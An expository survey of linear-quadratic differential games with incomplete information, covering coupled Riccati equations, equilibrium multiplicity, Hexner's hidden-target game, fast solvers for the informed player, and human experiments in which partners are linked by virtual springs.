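# Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with Unknown Objectives, in Human-Robot Interaction and Multi-Agent Control

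## The basic game and what it means not to know the other player's objective

A linear-quadratic (LQ) differential game is a mathematical model of two or more decision-makers who act continuously on one shared system, each with its own aim. The system is linear, meaning that its rate of change is a weighted sum of its present state and the players' actions. The aims are quadratic, meaning that each player tries to minimise a quantity that grows with the square of the system's distance from where that player wants it and with the square of the player's own effort. According to Engwerda's *The Solution Set of the n-Player Scalar Feedback Nash Algebraic Riccati Equations* (1999), Starr and Ho first analysed the version with a fixed end time in 1969, and economists later used the model to study questions such as how to coordinate macroeconomic policy. In robotics, the players may be a person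 and a machine that carry a load together or share a steering wheel.

The model is appealing partly because it can often be solved. *Algorithms for computing Nash equilibria in deterministic LQ games* (Engwerda, 2006), a review of solution methods, gives another reason: when players have already settled on a good course in a nonlinear problem and want to correct small disturbances around it, the correction problem is roughly linear-quadratic.

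The textbook theory assumes that every player knows every other player's cost. A robot holding one end of a table, for example, does not know how quickly the person at the other end wants to set it down, or where. When at least one player does not know another's cost, the game has incomplete information. Methods for these games differ in what they assume each player knows, what has been proved about them, and whether they have been tested with people.

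### Two agents and one object

Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *PACE*, illustrate the problem with two robot arms that move a single object. Suppose the object slides along a straight track. Its state x then lists two numbers, its distance from the target and its velocity, and the two arms apply forces u₁ and u₂. The motion obeys

ẋ = Ax + B₁u₁ + B₂u₂,

where ẋ is the rate of change of x. The matrix A describes how the object moves when nobody pushes, and B₁ and B₂ describe what each arm's force does to it. Player i wants to minimise

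Jᵢ = ∫₀^∞ (xᵀQᵢx + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ) dt.

The matrix Qᵢ sets player i's penalty for being off target or moving fast, and Rᵢ sets the penalty for its own effort. Multiplying both by the same factor doesn't change the player's behavior, so an observer can at best learn their ratio. Soltanian and Zhang fix Rᵢ at the identity matrix and treat Qᵢ as the unknown, which is the player's cost parameter. If the two players have different goal positions for the object, each player's goal position is a cost parameter too. The game is general-sum, meaning one player's loss need not be the other's gain. For example, both arms may have the same target for the object, with their objectives differing only in which arm should do the pushing.

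Each player follows a policy, a rule that turns the current state into an action. In LQ games, policies are usually linear, uᵢ = −Kᵢx, where the matrix Kᵢ is the player's gain. A pair of such policies is a feedback Nash equilibrium if neither player can lower its own cost by changing its policy while the other player's policy stays fixed.

To find one, hold player 2's policy fixed. Player 1 then faces an ordinary control problem, and the lowest cost it can reach from state x is a quadratic function, V₁(x) = xᵀP₁x, for some symmetric matrix P₁. Along the best course, the cost that player 1 pays in the next instant exactly matches the fall in V₁:

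0 = min over u₁ of { xᵀQ₁x + u₁ᵀR₁u₁ + 2xᵀP₁(Ax + B₁u₁ + B₂u₂) }.

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. The expression in braces is quadratic in u₁, so its minimum lies where the derivative vanishes, at u₁ = −R₁⁻¹B₁ᵀP₁x. Player 2's best action has the same form. Putting both back into the two equations, and requiring them to hold for every x, gives

0 = (A − S₂P₂)ᵀP₁ + P₁(A − S₂P₂) − P₁S₁P₁ + Q₁,

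0 = (A − S₁P₁)ᵀP₂ + P₂(A − S₁P₁) − P₂S₂P₂ + Q₂,

with Sᵢ short for BᵢRᵢ⁻¹Bᵢᵀ. These are the coupled Riccati equations. Given P₂, the first is the standard equation of single-player control with A − S₂P₂ in place of A: for player 1, the other's reactions are simply part of how the object moves. But P₂ depends on Q₂, so player 1 cannot work out even its own gain without knowing what player 2 wants. Engwerda states the exact correspondence. Every solution that brings the system to rest is a feedback Nash equilibrium in linear policies, every such equilibrium comes from a solution of this kind, and player i's cost from the starting state x₀ is x₀ᵀPᵢx₀.

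### A game small enough to solve by hand

Let the state be a single number, the distance from the target, and let its rate of change be the sum of the two pushes: ẋ = u₁ + u₂, with costs ∫(qᵢx² + uᵢ²)dt and x(0) = 1. The matrices become numbers, and the Riccati equations shrink to

p₁² + 2p₁p₂ = q₁ and p₂² + 2p₁p₂ = q₂.

With q₁ = 5 and q₂ = 8, the solution is p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 2, since 1 + 4 = 5 and 4 + 4 = 8. In this game pᵢ is both player i's gain and player i's cost, so player 1's cost is 1 and player 2's is 2. The distance shrinks as e^(−3t). The player who puts more weight on the error applies more control to reduce it.

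Now suppose player 1 wrongly believes that q₂ is 5. It thinks the game is symmetric, solves 3p² = 5, and plays a gain of about 1.29, while player 2 keeps its gain of 2. The distance now shrinks at rate 3.29. By direct integration, player 1's cost is (5 + 1.29²)/(2 × 3.29), about 1.01, and player 2's is (8 + 2²)/(2 × 3.29), about 1.82. Player 1 expects less effort from player 2 than it gets, so it works harder than it should, and player 2 benefits. Player 1's loss is smaller than player 2's benefit because player 1's original gain minimized its own cost, so a small change in either direction raises that cost only slightly, whereas any increase in player 1's gain lowers player 2's cost.

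If player 2 notices and readjusts, it lowers its gain to about 1.82. Its own cost hardly changes, but player 1's rises to 1.07. If player 1 instead overestimated how much player 2 cares, and player 2 kept its gain at 2, both would be worse off because player 1 would push too little.

### One equilibrium or several

All of this assumes that the game has exactly one equilibrium. The example does, because its system stays still without control input. In *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games*, Başar and Zhu (2011) prove that a scalar game of this type, with dynamics ẋ = ax + b₁u₁ + b₂u₂, has exactly one feedback equilibrium when a = 0.

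A game can have several equilibria when the system is unstable without control. Engwerda works through ẋ = 3x + 2u₁ + 2u₂, where player i's cost is ∫(2x² + uᵢ²)dt. From x(0) = 1 there are three equilibria. In the first, both players use a gain of 1.46 and each has a cost of 0.73. In the second, player 1 uses a gain of 2 and has a cost of 1, while player 2 uses a gain of 1 and has a cost of 0.5. In the third, they swap roles. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which it uses a gain of 1. If both act on that preference, each has a cost of 1.5, which is higher than either player's cost in any of the three equilibria. So a player may know the other's cost function exactly and still not know what the other will do.

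Under Engwerda's conditions, a game between two identical players has more than one equilibrium when a exceeds √(b²q/r), where r is the weight on effort. In the example, this threshold is √8, or about 2.83, so a = 3 lies just above it. With N players on a scalar system and positive cost weights, there are always between 1 and 2^N − 1 equilibria. The upper limit is 3 for two players and 1,023 for ten, and the game reaches it when the players differ and the system is unstable enough. For systems with several state variables, the 2006 review reports that the number of equilibria can be anywhere from zero to infinity, and that no algorithm then available could list them all.

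A fixed end time removes the ambiguity, at least among linear policies. The Riccati equations become differential equations that one solves backwards from the end, and if they have a solution on the whole interval, the linear equilibrium is unique. Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games*, show for the discrete-time version that any long-run equilibrium can come out of a finite game, given a suitable terminal cost, which is the term in each player's objective that penalizes the final state. In a game with three equilibria, they tried a million combinations of terminal costs, and the backward calculation converged to one or another equilibrium depending on the terminal costs. In other simulated games, it fell into a repeating cycle or never settled. A designer who uses a distant end time to single out a long-run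 equilibrium may therefore be choosing which one by picking a terminal cost for convenience. Nonlinear equilibria might also exist, and nobody has a general method for computing them.

### Plans fixed in advance and policies that react

A feedback policy lets each player respond to the current state. In open-loop play, by contrast, the players see only the initial state, choose all their actions at the start, and cannot revise them. Engwerda describes this as handing the plans to an authority that enforces them as binding commitments. Feedback play needs no such authority, and its policies remain optimal if a disturbance pushes the object off course.

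With a single controller and no disturbances, the best open-loop plan and the best feedback policy produce the same motion. The same holds in two-player zero-sum LQ games when each kind of equilibrium exists and is unique, a textbook result that *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) takes as its starting point. In general-sum games, the open-loop and feedback equilibria can differ considerably. For the game with q₁ = 5 and q₂ = 8, Başar and Zhu's formula gives open-loop costs of 0.96 and 1.79, both lower than the feedback costs of 1 and 2.

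| Arrangement | Initial push, player 1 | Initial push, player 2 | Cost, player 1 | Cost, player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback equilibrium | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 1.39 | 2.22 | 0.96 | 1.79 |
| Joint plan that minimises the sum of costs | 2.55 | 2.55 | 1.13 | 1.42 |

Under feedback, each player pushes in proportion to the error. If one eases off, the error stays larger and the other makes up part of the difference, so both have reason to leave work to their partner. Fixed plans remove this incentive because they don't respond when a player eases off. Only the joint plan minimizes the total cost, but player 1 would not willingly agree to it because player 1's own cost is higher there than in either equilibrium.

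More information can thus make everyone worse off. Başar and Zhu point out that this cannot happen in zero-sum games or when all players share one cost function, but that in other games the effects vary. They cite a static game with random quantities and quadratic costs in which giving one player better information lowers both players' average costs, but leaves the better-informed player with a higher average cost than its otherwise identical partner. In a model of two competing firms, the better-informed firm gains and the other loses.

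Open-loop players commit at the same moment. If one of them commits first and the other responds optimally, the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the players are called leader and follower. In the small example, suppose player 1 leads by announcing a constant gain that it cannot later change. Player 2 makes up most of the shortfall whatever the announcement, and player 1 does best to announce a gain of zero. Its cost is then 0.88 instead of 1, while player 2 pushes alone with a gain of 2.83 and has a cost of 2.83. Player 2 would also announce zero if it led. The leader's advantage depends entirely on the commitment, because once player 2 has settled on 2.83, player 1 would lower its own cost by helping. *Linear-Quadratic Two-Person Differential Game* (Feng, Hu and Huang, 2024) treats Nash and Stackelberg games in one framework, with a Riccati equation for the feedback form of each.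 In human-robot work, choosing between the two equilibria means making an assumption about whether a person takes the machine's behavior as fixed and adapts to it, or acts on equal terms with it.

### Three things a player may not know

In the standard feedback game, a player sees the state but not the other player's policy. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*. The player can still compute the other's policy if it knows the other's cost and the equilibrium is unique. Three different gaps in its knowledge can prevent this.

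A player may not know the other player's cost, may not see the other's actions, as when a robot has no sensor for the force a person applies, or may not know the dynamics, given by the matrices A, B₁ and B₂. In Soltanian and Zhang's game, both players know the matrices and observe the full state, but neither sees the other's force or knows its Qᵢ. In *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games*, Janani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) group unknown costs and unknown dynamics together as incomplete information, which they distinguish from games in which players receive private, noisy observations of a hidden state. They study another case, in which each player sees the states of only some of the others.

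Hidden actions are often the least serious of the three. In the scalar game, player 1 knows its own push and can measure how fast the object moves, so it can find player 2's push by subtraction, u₂ = ẋ − u₁. Dividing by the distance gives player 2's gain, 2, and the Riccati equation then gives q₂ = 2² + 2 × 1 × 2 = 8. With measurement noise, the same method still works but gives approximate values.

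Unknown dynamics are a bigger problem. Suppose the object obeys ẋ = u₁ + bu₂ and player 1 does not know b, the strength of player 2's push. Subtracting u₁ from ẋ now gives player 1 only the product bu₂. A partner with half the strength who weights the error four times as heavily (b = ½, q₂ = 32) produces exactly the same motion as the original partner, so player 1 cannot distinguish them by observation, even though their objectives are very different. Most methods for inferring a partner's cost function therefore start from a known model of the object or vehicle.

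Even with a good model, the motion itself has to contain the answer. On the straight track the state has two components, distance and velocity, and player 2's gain has two entries, one for each. If the object happens to glide in with its velocity always in the same proportion to its distance, player 1 sees only one combination of the two entries, and infinitely many gains fit the data equally well. The standard requirement that rules this out is persistent excitation: there must be a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, for every time t,

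∫ₜ^(t+T) x(s)x(s)ᵀ ds ≥ αI,

where I is the identity matrix and the inequality means that the difference is positive semidefinite. In words, during every window of length T the state must move appreciably in every direction. Soltanian and Zhang need the motion they record to be persistently exciting for their proof that the players' estimates converge to the true costs.

Controlling the system well makes it harder to learn the other player's objective, because the controller drives the error to zero, and an error of zero contains no information about either player's gain. In the scalar game, 95 per cent of the error is gone after one unit of time. New targets produce more motion to learn from, but a task that ends in a steady hold may leave the other player's cost undetermined however long it lasts.

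### Beliefs about beliefs

So far player 1 has treated player 2 as something to measure, but player 2 is also reasoning, possibly about player 1's measurements. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the standard model of such situations in a three-part paper published in 1967 and 1968. Each player has a type, which contains all its private information. In an LQ game, the type is the player's cost parameter. Before play begins, the types are drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, and each player learns only its own type. A strategy specifies a policy for every type the player could have, and each player minimises its expected cost given its belief, which is a probability distribution over the other player's type. This model turns uncertainty about which game is being played into uncertainty about a random draw, which ordinary game theory can handle. In a game that unfolds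 over time, each player also revises its belief as it observes the state.

The scalar example shows why that revision is delicate. Suppose player 2 is informed and knows both cost parameters, while player 1 is uninformed and thinks that q₂ is either 5 or 8. Player 1 plans to watch the motion briefly and infer q₂ from player 2's gain, taking 1.29 to mean 5 and 2 to mean 8. But player 2, whose true value is 8, can play 1.29. Player 1 then concludes that q₂ = 5 and settles on 1.29 as well. Even if player 2 has to keep playing 1.29 forever, its cost is (8 + 1.29²)/(2 × 2.58), about 1.87, which is less than the 2 it incurs when player 1 knows the truth. Player 1's cost rises from 1 to 1.29.

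A fully rational player 1 would anticipate this and would not take a gain of 1.29 at face value. It would have to ask what player 2 expects it to infer, player 2 would have to ask how suspicious player 1 is, and so on indefinitely. When neither player knows the other's cost, both face this regress at once. Harsanyi's construction contains the regress by including beliefs in the players' types, but those beliefs then become part of the state of the game. Because a belief about a cost matrix is a probability distribution over matrices, the Riccati equations are no longer enough to compute a solution. Soltanian and Zhang note that whether equilibria exist in general-sum differential games with incomplete information is still an open question, though zero-sum games are better understood.

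A robot that must choose a force every hundredth of a second has no time to resolve the regress, so engineers cut it short. They commonly replace the distribution with a single best guess and act as though it were correct. They also let one player learn and treat all the others as fully informed, fit the costs beforehand to recorded data, or have each player minimise only its immediate cost. Under the informed-peer assumption, which is often used, player 1 infers q₂ as if player 2 already knew q₁, which biases the estimate when player 2 is still learning. Soltanian and Zhang go one level further by having player 1 estimate both q₂ and what player 2 currently believes about q₁, while player 2 does the same for player 1.

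## A pursuit game with a hidden target

In some zero-sum games, the regress of beliefs about beliefs ends without approximation. The standard example comes from G. Hexner's *A differential game of incomplete information* (1979), in which two players race towards one of two possible targets. Player 1 knows which target counts, and player 2 has to infer it from player 1's movements. Player 2 has no secret, and both players see everything that happens, so player 1 can always work out what player 2 believes. The game therefore contains only one belief, player 2's belief about the target, and both players know it.

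### The race and its costs

Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, restate the game as follows. Each player has its own state and its own linear dynamics, ẋᵢ = Aᵢxᵢ + Bᵢuᵢ. Before play begins, chance picks θ = 1 or θ = −1, which puts the target at z or at −z. Both players know the odds, but only player 1 learns the result. Player 1 minimises and player 2 maximises the expected value of

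J = ∫₀ᵀ (u₁ᵀR₁u₁ − u₂ᵀR₂u₂) dt + ‖x₁(T) − zθ‖² − ‖x₂(T) − zθ‖²,

where the last two terms are weighted squared distances from the target at the final time T. Each player wants to finish near the target without spending much effort, and each benefits when the other misses or has to work hard.

Neither player can push the other. If player 2 also knew θ, the game would split into two single-player problems. Player 1's motion affects player 2 only by giving it information about θ.

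A one-dimensional version shows what is at stake. Let both players start at rest in the middle of a straight track, with targets at +1 and −1, equal odds and T = 1, and let each control its own acceleration. Take effort weights of 0.025 for player 1 and 0.1 for player 2, which are the weights that Ghimire and colleagues use along the axis separating their two targets. Player 1 can therefore accelerate more cheaply. A player who stands still until time t and then heads for the right target pays, at best,

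Kᵢ(t) = 3rᵢ / (3rᵢ + (1 − t)³),

where rᵢ is its effort weight. If player 1 sets off at once, player 2 sees the direction and sets off too. With exact observations, a slight lean gives the target away as surely as a sprint does. Player 1 therefore has to choose when to start using what it knows.

| Player 1 heads for the target at | Cost, player 1 | Cost, player 2 | Payoff J |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 0.07 | 0.23 | −0.16 |
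| t = 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.42 | −0.26 |
| t = 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| t = 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.95 | −0.12 |
| never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Waiting hurts both players, but at first it hurts player 2 more, because player 2 needs the time more. By standing still until t = 0.47, player 1 doubles its advantage compared with the game in which the target is public. After that, further delay hurts player 1 more than player 2.

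### The critical time

The general solution has the same shape. Each player's best control is a feedback law that steers towards some point on the line between the two targets. Call that point θ̃ᵢ, player i's aim, where 1 and −1 are the targets and 0 is halfway. Up to a constant, the payoff becomes

J = E ∫₀ᵀ [ d₁(t)(θ̃₁ − θ)² − d₂(t)(θ̃₂ − θ)² ] dt.

The weight dᵢ(t) is the loss player i incurs, per unit of time, for aiming one unit away from the true target at time t. It comes from player i's single-player Riccati equation, so either player can compute both weights before the game starts.

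While player 1 hides, both players aim at 0, both are wrong by one unit, and J changes at the rate d₁ − d₂. Once player 1 reveals the target, both aim correctly and the rate is zero. Player 1 should therefore reveal at the time t_r that minimises

∫₀ᵗ (d₁(s) − d₂(s)) ds.

Both types of player 1 play identically until this critical time, then each heads openly for its own target. In the one-dimensional race, the integral equals the change in K₁(t) − K₂(t) from its starting value. Setting the integral's derivative to zero gives (1 − t_r)³ = 3√(r₁r₂) = 0.15, so t_r ≈ 0.47. If the penalty on effort were halved for both players, the critical time would move to 0.58, since both could make up ground faster. If the targets are not equally likely, the players aim at the probability-weighted average target instead of the midpoint during the first phase, but the critical time stays the same.

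In the one-dimensional race, where d₁ is smaller than d₂ before t_r and larger afterwards, we can check in a few lines that this is an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 follows the plan. Before t_r, player 2 has learned nothing, so its expected squared error is at least 1 whatever it does. After t_r, it can do no better than aim correctly. Player 2 therefore cannot raise J by deviating.

Player 2's side is less obvious. Ghimire and colleagues describe its strategy as strictly following player 1, and in equilibrium the two aims do coincide at every moment. But a pursuer who copied blindly from the start would be open to feints. By aiming at the wrong target early on, player 1 would pay 4d₁ and make player 2 pay 4d₂, which is a better exchange than standing still. Player 2 can prevent this by leaning only d₁/d₂ as far as player 1 does until t_r, and copying fully afterwards. Ignoring its reaction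 delay, J then changes before t_r at the rate

(d₁ − d₂) + d₁(1 − d₁/d₂)θ̃₁²

whichever target is the true one. The second term is never negative, so player 1 gains nothing by leaning either way.

An informed player cannot always benefit from its information. When the effort weights are swapped, the informed player has the heavier penalty on acceleration. Revealing the target at any time before the end then helps player 2 more than it helps player 1, and the minimum moves to t = T. Player 1 never heads for the target, and both players finish where they started.

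### When a zero-sum game has a value

Hexner's argument depends on the special form of his game, but Cardaliaguet (2006), in *Differential games with asymmetric information*, proved that a broad class of zero-sum differential games with private types has a value. This means that the lowest expected payoff the minimising player can guarantee equals the highest the maximising player can guarantee.

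In Cardaliaguet's game both players may have secrets. Chance draws a type for each of them, independently and from known finite lists, and the pair of types determines the payoff at a fixed final time. The theorem requires that

- each player's control comes from a closed and bounded set in finitely many dimensions;
- the dynamics are bounded, continuous and Lipschitz in the state, which means that nearby states change at similar rates;
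- the terminal payoffs are bounded and Lipschitz;
- both players observe each other's controls;
- Isaacs' condition holds, so that at each instant it makes no difference which player picks its control first.

Players may randomise. Each reacts to the other after a small delay, so any two strategies produce one definite course of play.

A linear-quadratic game satisfies Isaacs' condition because the two controls enter the dynamics and the costs as separate terms. However, the usual LQ game violates the theorem's boundedness conditions, since it puts no limit on the controls and quadratic costs can grow without limit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the textbook LQ game. It does apply if the controls are capped, because the state can then travel only a limited distance in a fixed time, which also limits the costs.

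Later work relaxed other restrictions. *Stochastic differential games with asymmetric information* (2007) proves that a value exists when random noise disturbs the motion, and *Differential Games with Asymmetric and Correlated Information* extends the theory to types that are not independent. Ghimire and colleagues added constraints on the state, such as requiring a football attacker to keep clear of a defender.

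### Why two types need at most two actions

A player with a continuous range of forces never needs to randomise over more than one force per type, although it could in principle randomise over infinitely many. This follows from a proof technique that game theorists call splitting.

Let p be the public belief, and let Ṽ(p) be player 1's expected loss if, for the next short interval, it acts the same way whatever its type, so that player 2 sees nothing that changes the belief. Player 1 can instead let its action depend on its type, perhaps with some randomness. Player 2 then updates by Bayes' rule to a new belief pᵏ with probability λᵏ, and player 1's expected loss is Σ λᵏṼ(pᵏ). Player 1 can choose any new beliefs whose weighted average is the old one, Σ λᵏpᵏ = p.

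With two types, p is a number between 0 and 1 and Ṽ is a curve over that interval. Averaging points on the curve gives points on or above its lower convex hull, which has the shape of a string stretched tight beneath the curve. Where the string touches the curve, player 1 gains nothing by signalling. Elsewhere the string runs straight between two points of the curve, and player 1 does best to split the belief between those two, which takes only two actions. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that I types need at most I points, for a discrete-time version of the game whose strategies approach those of the continuous game as the time steps shrink. To produce the split, type i plays action k with probability λᵏpᵏᵢ/pᵢ, where pᵏ is the belief after action k and λᵏ is its weight in the average.

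In Hexner's game, the curve is 4p(1 − p) multiplied by a number that is negative before the critical time and positive just after it. The curve is therefore convex at first, so player 1 hides the target. It then becomes concave, so player 1 reveals the target and the belief jumps to 0 or 1.

In other games, the informed player does best by revealing its type only partly. Ghimire and colleagues analyse a zero-sum variant of a classic signalling game in which player 1, the maximiser, is tough with probability 1/3 and weak otherwise. Player 1 orders beer or quiche, and player 2 then decides whether to bully it. Player 1's expected payoff is −1/3 whether it reveals its type or orders quiche regardless of type. In equilibrium, the tough type always orders beer and the weak type orders it a quarter of the time. Player 2 then infers that player 1 is tough with probability 2/3 after beer and certainly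 weak after quiche, and player 1's expected payoff rises to −1/6.

The result makes large games tractable. A solver that divides each player's controls into U options over K time steps must search about U^(2K) courses of play, whereas player 1's equilibrium needs a tree with only I^K. Ghimire and colleagues used this to solve a simulated football play with 22 players and ten time steps in under 30 minutes on a laptop. With a coarse grid of ten values per action dimension, the same game would have about 10^440 branches. For the first half second, the attackers hide which of two plays they are running.

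### A faster solver for linear-quadratic games

Half an hour is too long for a robot that must react during the game. Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, shorten the calculation by combining the small tree with the linear-quadratic structure. Their method splits player 1's problem into an outer choice of how much to reveal and when, and an inner choice of how to move given what has become public.

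The tree starts from the initial state and belief. At each node, player 1 takes one of I actions, and each action leads to a new node, so a node corresponds to the sequence of actions player 2 has seen so far. With two types and ten steps, there are 1,023 nodes at which player 1 acts and 1,024 endpoints. The outer variables are the signalling probabilities αᵢₐ, the chance that type i takes action a at a given node. The solver starts from an initial guess for these probabilities and repeats four operations.

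First it works forwards through the tree, updating the belief with Bayes' rule. At a node with belief p, action a occurs with probability λₐ = Σᵢ pᵢαᵢₐ, and afterwards the probability of type i is αᵢₐpᵢ/λₐ. Suppose the types are equally likely, and type 1 takes the first action with probability 0.8 and type 2 with probability 0.4. Player 2 sees that action with probability 0.6 and then assigns probability 2/3 to type 1. After the other action, Player 2 assigns probability 1/4 to type 1.

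The solver then averages the types' cost matrices at each node, weighted by the belief at that node. Because this belief is Player 2's only information about the type, each branch becomes an ordinary zero-sum LQ game in which both players act as though the average cost were the true one.

It then works backwards from the endpoints. If the value after a step is quadratic in the state with matrix P⁺, the best pair of controls for that step solves a set of linear equations, and the value before the step is again quadratic, with matrix

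P = AᵀP⁺A − AᵀP⁺B H⁻¹ BᵀP⁺A, where H = diag(τR̄, −τS̄) + BᵀP⁺B.

Here A and B describe the motion over one step of length τ, B contains both players' input matrices side by side, and R̄ and S̄ are the averaged effort penalties. One recursion is enough for both players because the game is zero-sum. At each node the solver averages the values of the branches with weights λₐ. It computes a linear and a constant term in the same way, and the linear term contains the positions of the targets.

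The value at the root of the tree is player 1's expected loss under the current signalling probabilities. Every operation used to compute it is differentiable, so in the last step the solver computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the probabilities and adjusts them in the direction that reduces the loss.

Ghimire and colleagues prove that the inner game has exactly one solution on every branch if the time step is short enough. The proof does not cover the outer search, which uses gradient descent on a problem that may not be convex, so the search could settle on a signalling plan that is only locally optimal. This makes it useful to compare the solver's results with a known solution. In a two-dimensional version of Hexner's game, with eight state variables and time steps of 0.1, the solver's policies matched the analytical solution and recovered a critical time of about 0.5. The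 solver took under 1 minute, compared with 5 minutes for the earlier method.

The second test has no such formula to check against. A drone must land in one of two zones while an adversary interferes. One type of drone is penalized mostly for horizontal error at the end, and the other for vertical error. In Hexner's game, the two types share the same quadratic penalties and differ only in the target, so the belief changes where the players aim but not their gains. In the landing game, the penalties differ, so the gains change with the belief, and the best time for the drone to reveal its type depends on where the players are.

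When random disturbances change the adversary's velocity, the drone can benefit from recomputing its plan at every step. Over 1,600 simulated runs, recomputing lowered the drone's cost by an average of 0.105 compared with keeping the original plan (95 per cent confidence interval 0.088 to 0.123). The standard deviation was 0.366, more than three times the average gain, so recomputing probably raised the cost in a large minority of runs. Each new solution took about 72 milliseconds on average, which fits within a 0.1-second step, but the standard deviation was 60 milliseconds, so some solutions must have taken longer than the step allows.

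These results apply only to the informed player. Finding player 2's strategy requires solving a separate dual game, in which player 2 tracks the loss that each possible type would suffer by responding optimally and guards against the worst case. Player 2 may need to randomise over I + 1 actions in this game. Ghimire and colleagues leave a fast method for solving it to future work because the dual game cannot exploit the linear-quadratic structure to the same extent. This matters for robots that work with people, since the robot is usually the one that doesn't know the other's objective. No one in this line of work has tested the strategies on people either, and people may not hide their intentions until the optimal moment or interpret a robot's movements by Bayes' rule.

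### Private costs without pure conflict

Two people carrying a table are not in a zero-sum game, and much of the theory above fails for them. The value theorem concerns a single number that one player minimizes and the other maximizes, and Cardaliaguet's proof relies on that opposition. The equilibria of a general-sum game can differ in how well each player does, so there is no single value whose existence one could prove.

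The closest positive result is in discrete time. Vasal and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Signaling equilibria for dynamic LQG games with asymmetric information*, study two players with general quadratic costs and a fixed number of steps. LQG stands for linear-quadratic-Gaussian, where "Gaussian" means that the noise and the initial uncertainty follow normal distributions. Each player privately observes its own type, a vector that changes linearly over time with some noise, and both players see all actions. Under certain conditions, the game has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every strategy is optimal given the players' beliefs and those beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. In this equilibrium, each player's action is a linear function of that player's type plus a term that depends only on public information.

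Beliefs then stay Gaussian, and a Kalman filter, the standard recursive estimator for linear systems, updates them. Unlike in ordinary control, the filter's accuracy depends on the players' strategies, because a player who reacts strongly to its type reveals more about it. Each player takes this into account when choosing how strongly to react. The calculation first runs backwards in time, solving a matrix equation for every degree of uncertainty the players might have, then runs forwards to compute the actual beliefs. Vasal and Anastasopoulos give sufficient conditions for the equation to have a solution, but only for the case where each player's action is a single number.

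Their types are private states, which can represent a private goal position g as a state that never changes, because (x − g)² is quadratic in x and g together, but not a private weight q on the error, because qx² is cubic. Linear strategies also leave little room to choose when to reveal the type, which matters in Hexner's game. If the type is one fixed number and the action depends on it at all, the other player can infer the type from the first move.

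Nobody has proved a counterpart to Cardaliaguet's theorem for continuous-time general-sum games with private costs, so the existence question that Soltanian and Zhang raise remains open. Methods that make a robot teach or conceal its objective therefore rely on approximations.

### Private measurements are a different problem

A second body of work, also called asymmetric information, covers games in which the players know each other's costs but have different information about the state. Bagchi and Basar (1981), in *Stackelberg Strategies in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, solved an early continuous-time case with a leader and a follower. Each player makes one noisy measurement of the initial state and can base its strategy only on that measurement.

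When measurements keep arriving, the players again face the full regress of estimating each other's estimates. A player with a private sensor knows something about the state that the other doesn't, so the players don't share a single public belief as they do in Hexner's game. Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information*, avoid the regress by assuming that each player expects the other's estimate to equal its own. They restrict the players to linear strategies, which are not optimal in general for such games, and obtain an approximate equilibrium.

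In *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (2026), the same three researchers instead let two players take turns responding to each other. Each response adds another layer of estimates, so the controllers keep growing. But in simulated spacecraft chases, the value of the game settled after a few rounds, and the deeper layers made almost no difference.

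That is encouraging for engineers who stop at one or two layers, but it does not apply to unknown costs, because Guan and colleagues assume that both players know all the penalty matrices. Otherwise, they write, a player would have to maintain a separate hierarchy of beliefs for every cost the other might have, along with a changing probability for each. They call this significantly harder and leave it to future work.

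## Pairs of people joined by a virtual spring

The coupled Riccati equations predict how two people will share a physical task if each has a quadratic cost and responds optimally to the other. Researchers test such predictions by linking people through robotic handles, which can simulate a spring between their hands. The experimenter sets each person's task and controls how much each can see or feel of the other.

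### Classic dilemmas as arm movements

Braun, Ortega and Wolpert turned the prisoner's dilemma into a reaching task in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (2009). In the original dilemma, two suspects each serve 3 years if both stay loyal and 7 if both accuse the other. If only one accuses, that one goes free and the other serves 10. In the motor version, each player pushed a handle forward to touch a wide bar while a simulated spring resisted. One end of the bar stood for cooperation (x = 0) and the other for defection (x = 1), and the places that the two players touched set the stiffness of both springs. Linear interpolation between the four outcomes makes player 1's stiffness proportional to

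3 − 3x₁ + 7x₂.

When a player moves towards defection, their own spring softens by the same amount whatever the partner does, and the partner's spring stiffens by more than twice that amount. Both players defect at the Nash equilibrium, although both would work less if they cooperated.

The players had to discover the payoffs by feel over 40 movements, after which the ends of the bar could swap roles. All eight pairs tended strongly towards mutual defection. Eight other people played both roles at once, one with each hand, and mostly cooperated.

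In a second game, two players moved a virtual mass to a target, and each saw and controlled its position along only one axis. In the Nash solution, each player pulls only along their own axis. If both pull along the diagonal instead, each needs about 30 per cent less force. On average, pairs pulled close to their own axes, while single players pulled close to the diagonal, but individual results varied widely.

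Neither game shows much about what people know of their partners. In the dilemma, someone who ignored the partner and looked for the softer spring would reach the Nash equilibrium. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest studying games in which the best action depends on what the partner does.

### Two via-points, each visible to one player

In *Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies in joint action*, Chackochan and Sanguineti (2019) studied such a game with 15 pairs of students. The partners sat at separate screens and could not see, hear or talk to each other. Each moved a cursor from the same start point to the same target, 10 cm away, in about two seconds. Each also had to pass through a via-point that only they could see. Player 1's was below the straight line from start to target, near the start, and player 2's was above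 the line, near the target.

A virtual spring pulled their hands together with a force of 1.5 newtons for every centimetre between them. After each movement, each player received a score that rewarded passing close to their own via-point and staying close to their partner. Both could score well by following the same S-shaped path through both via-points, but the experimenters gave neither player any clue about the other's task.

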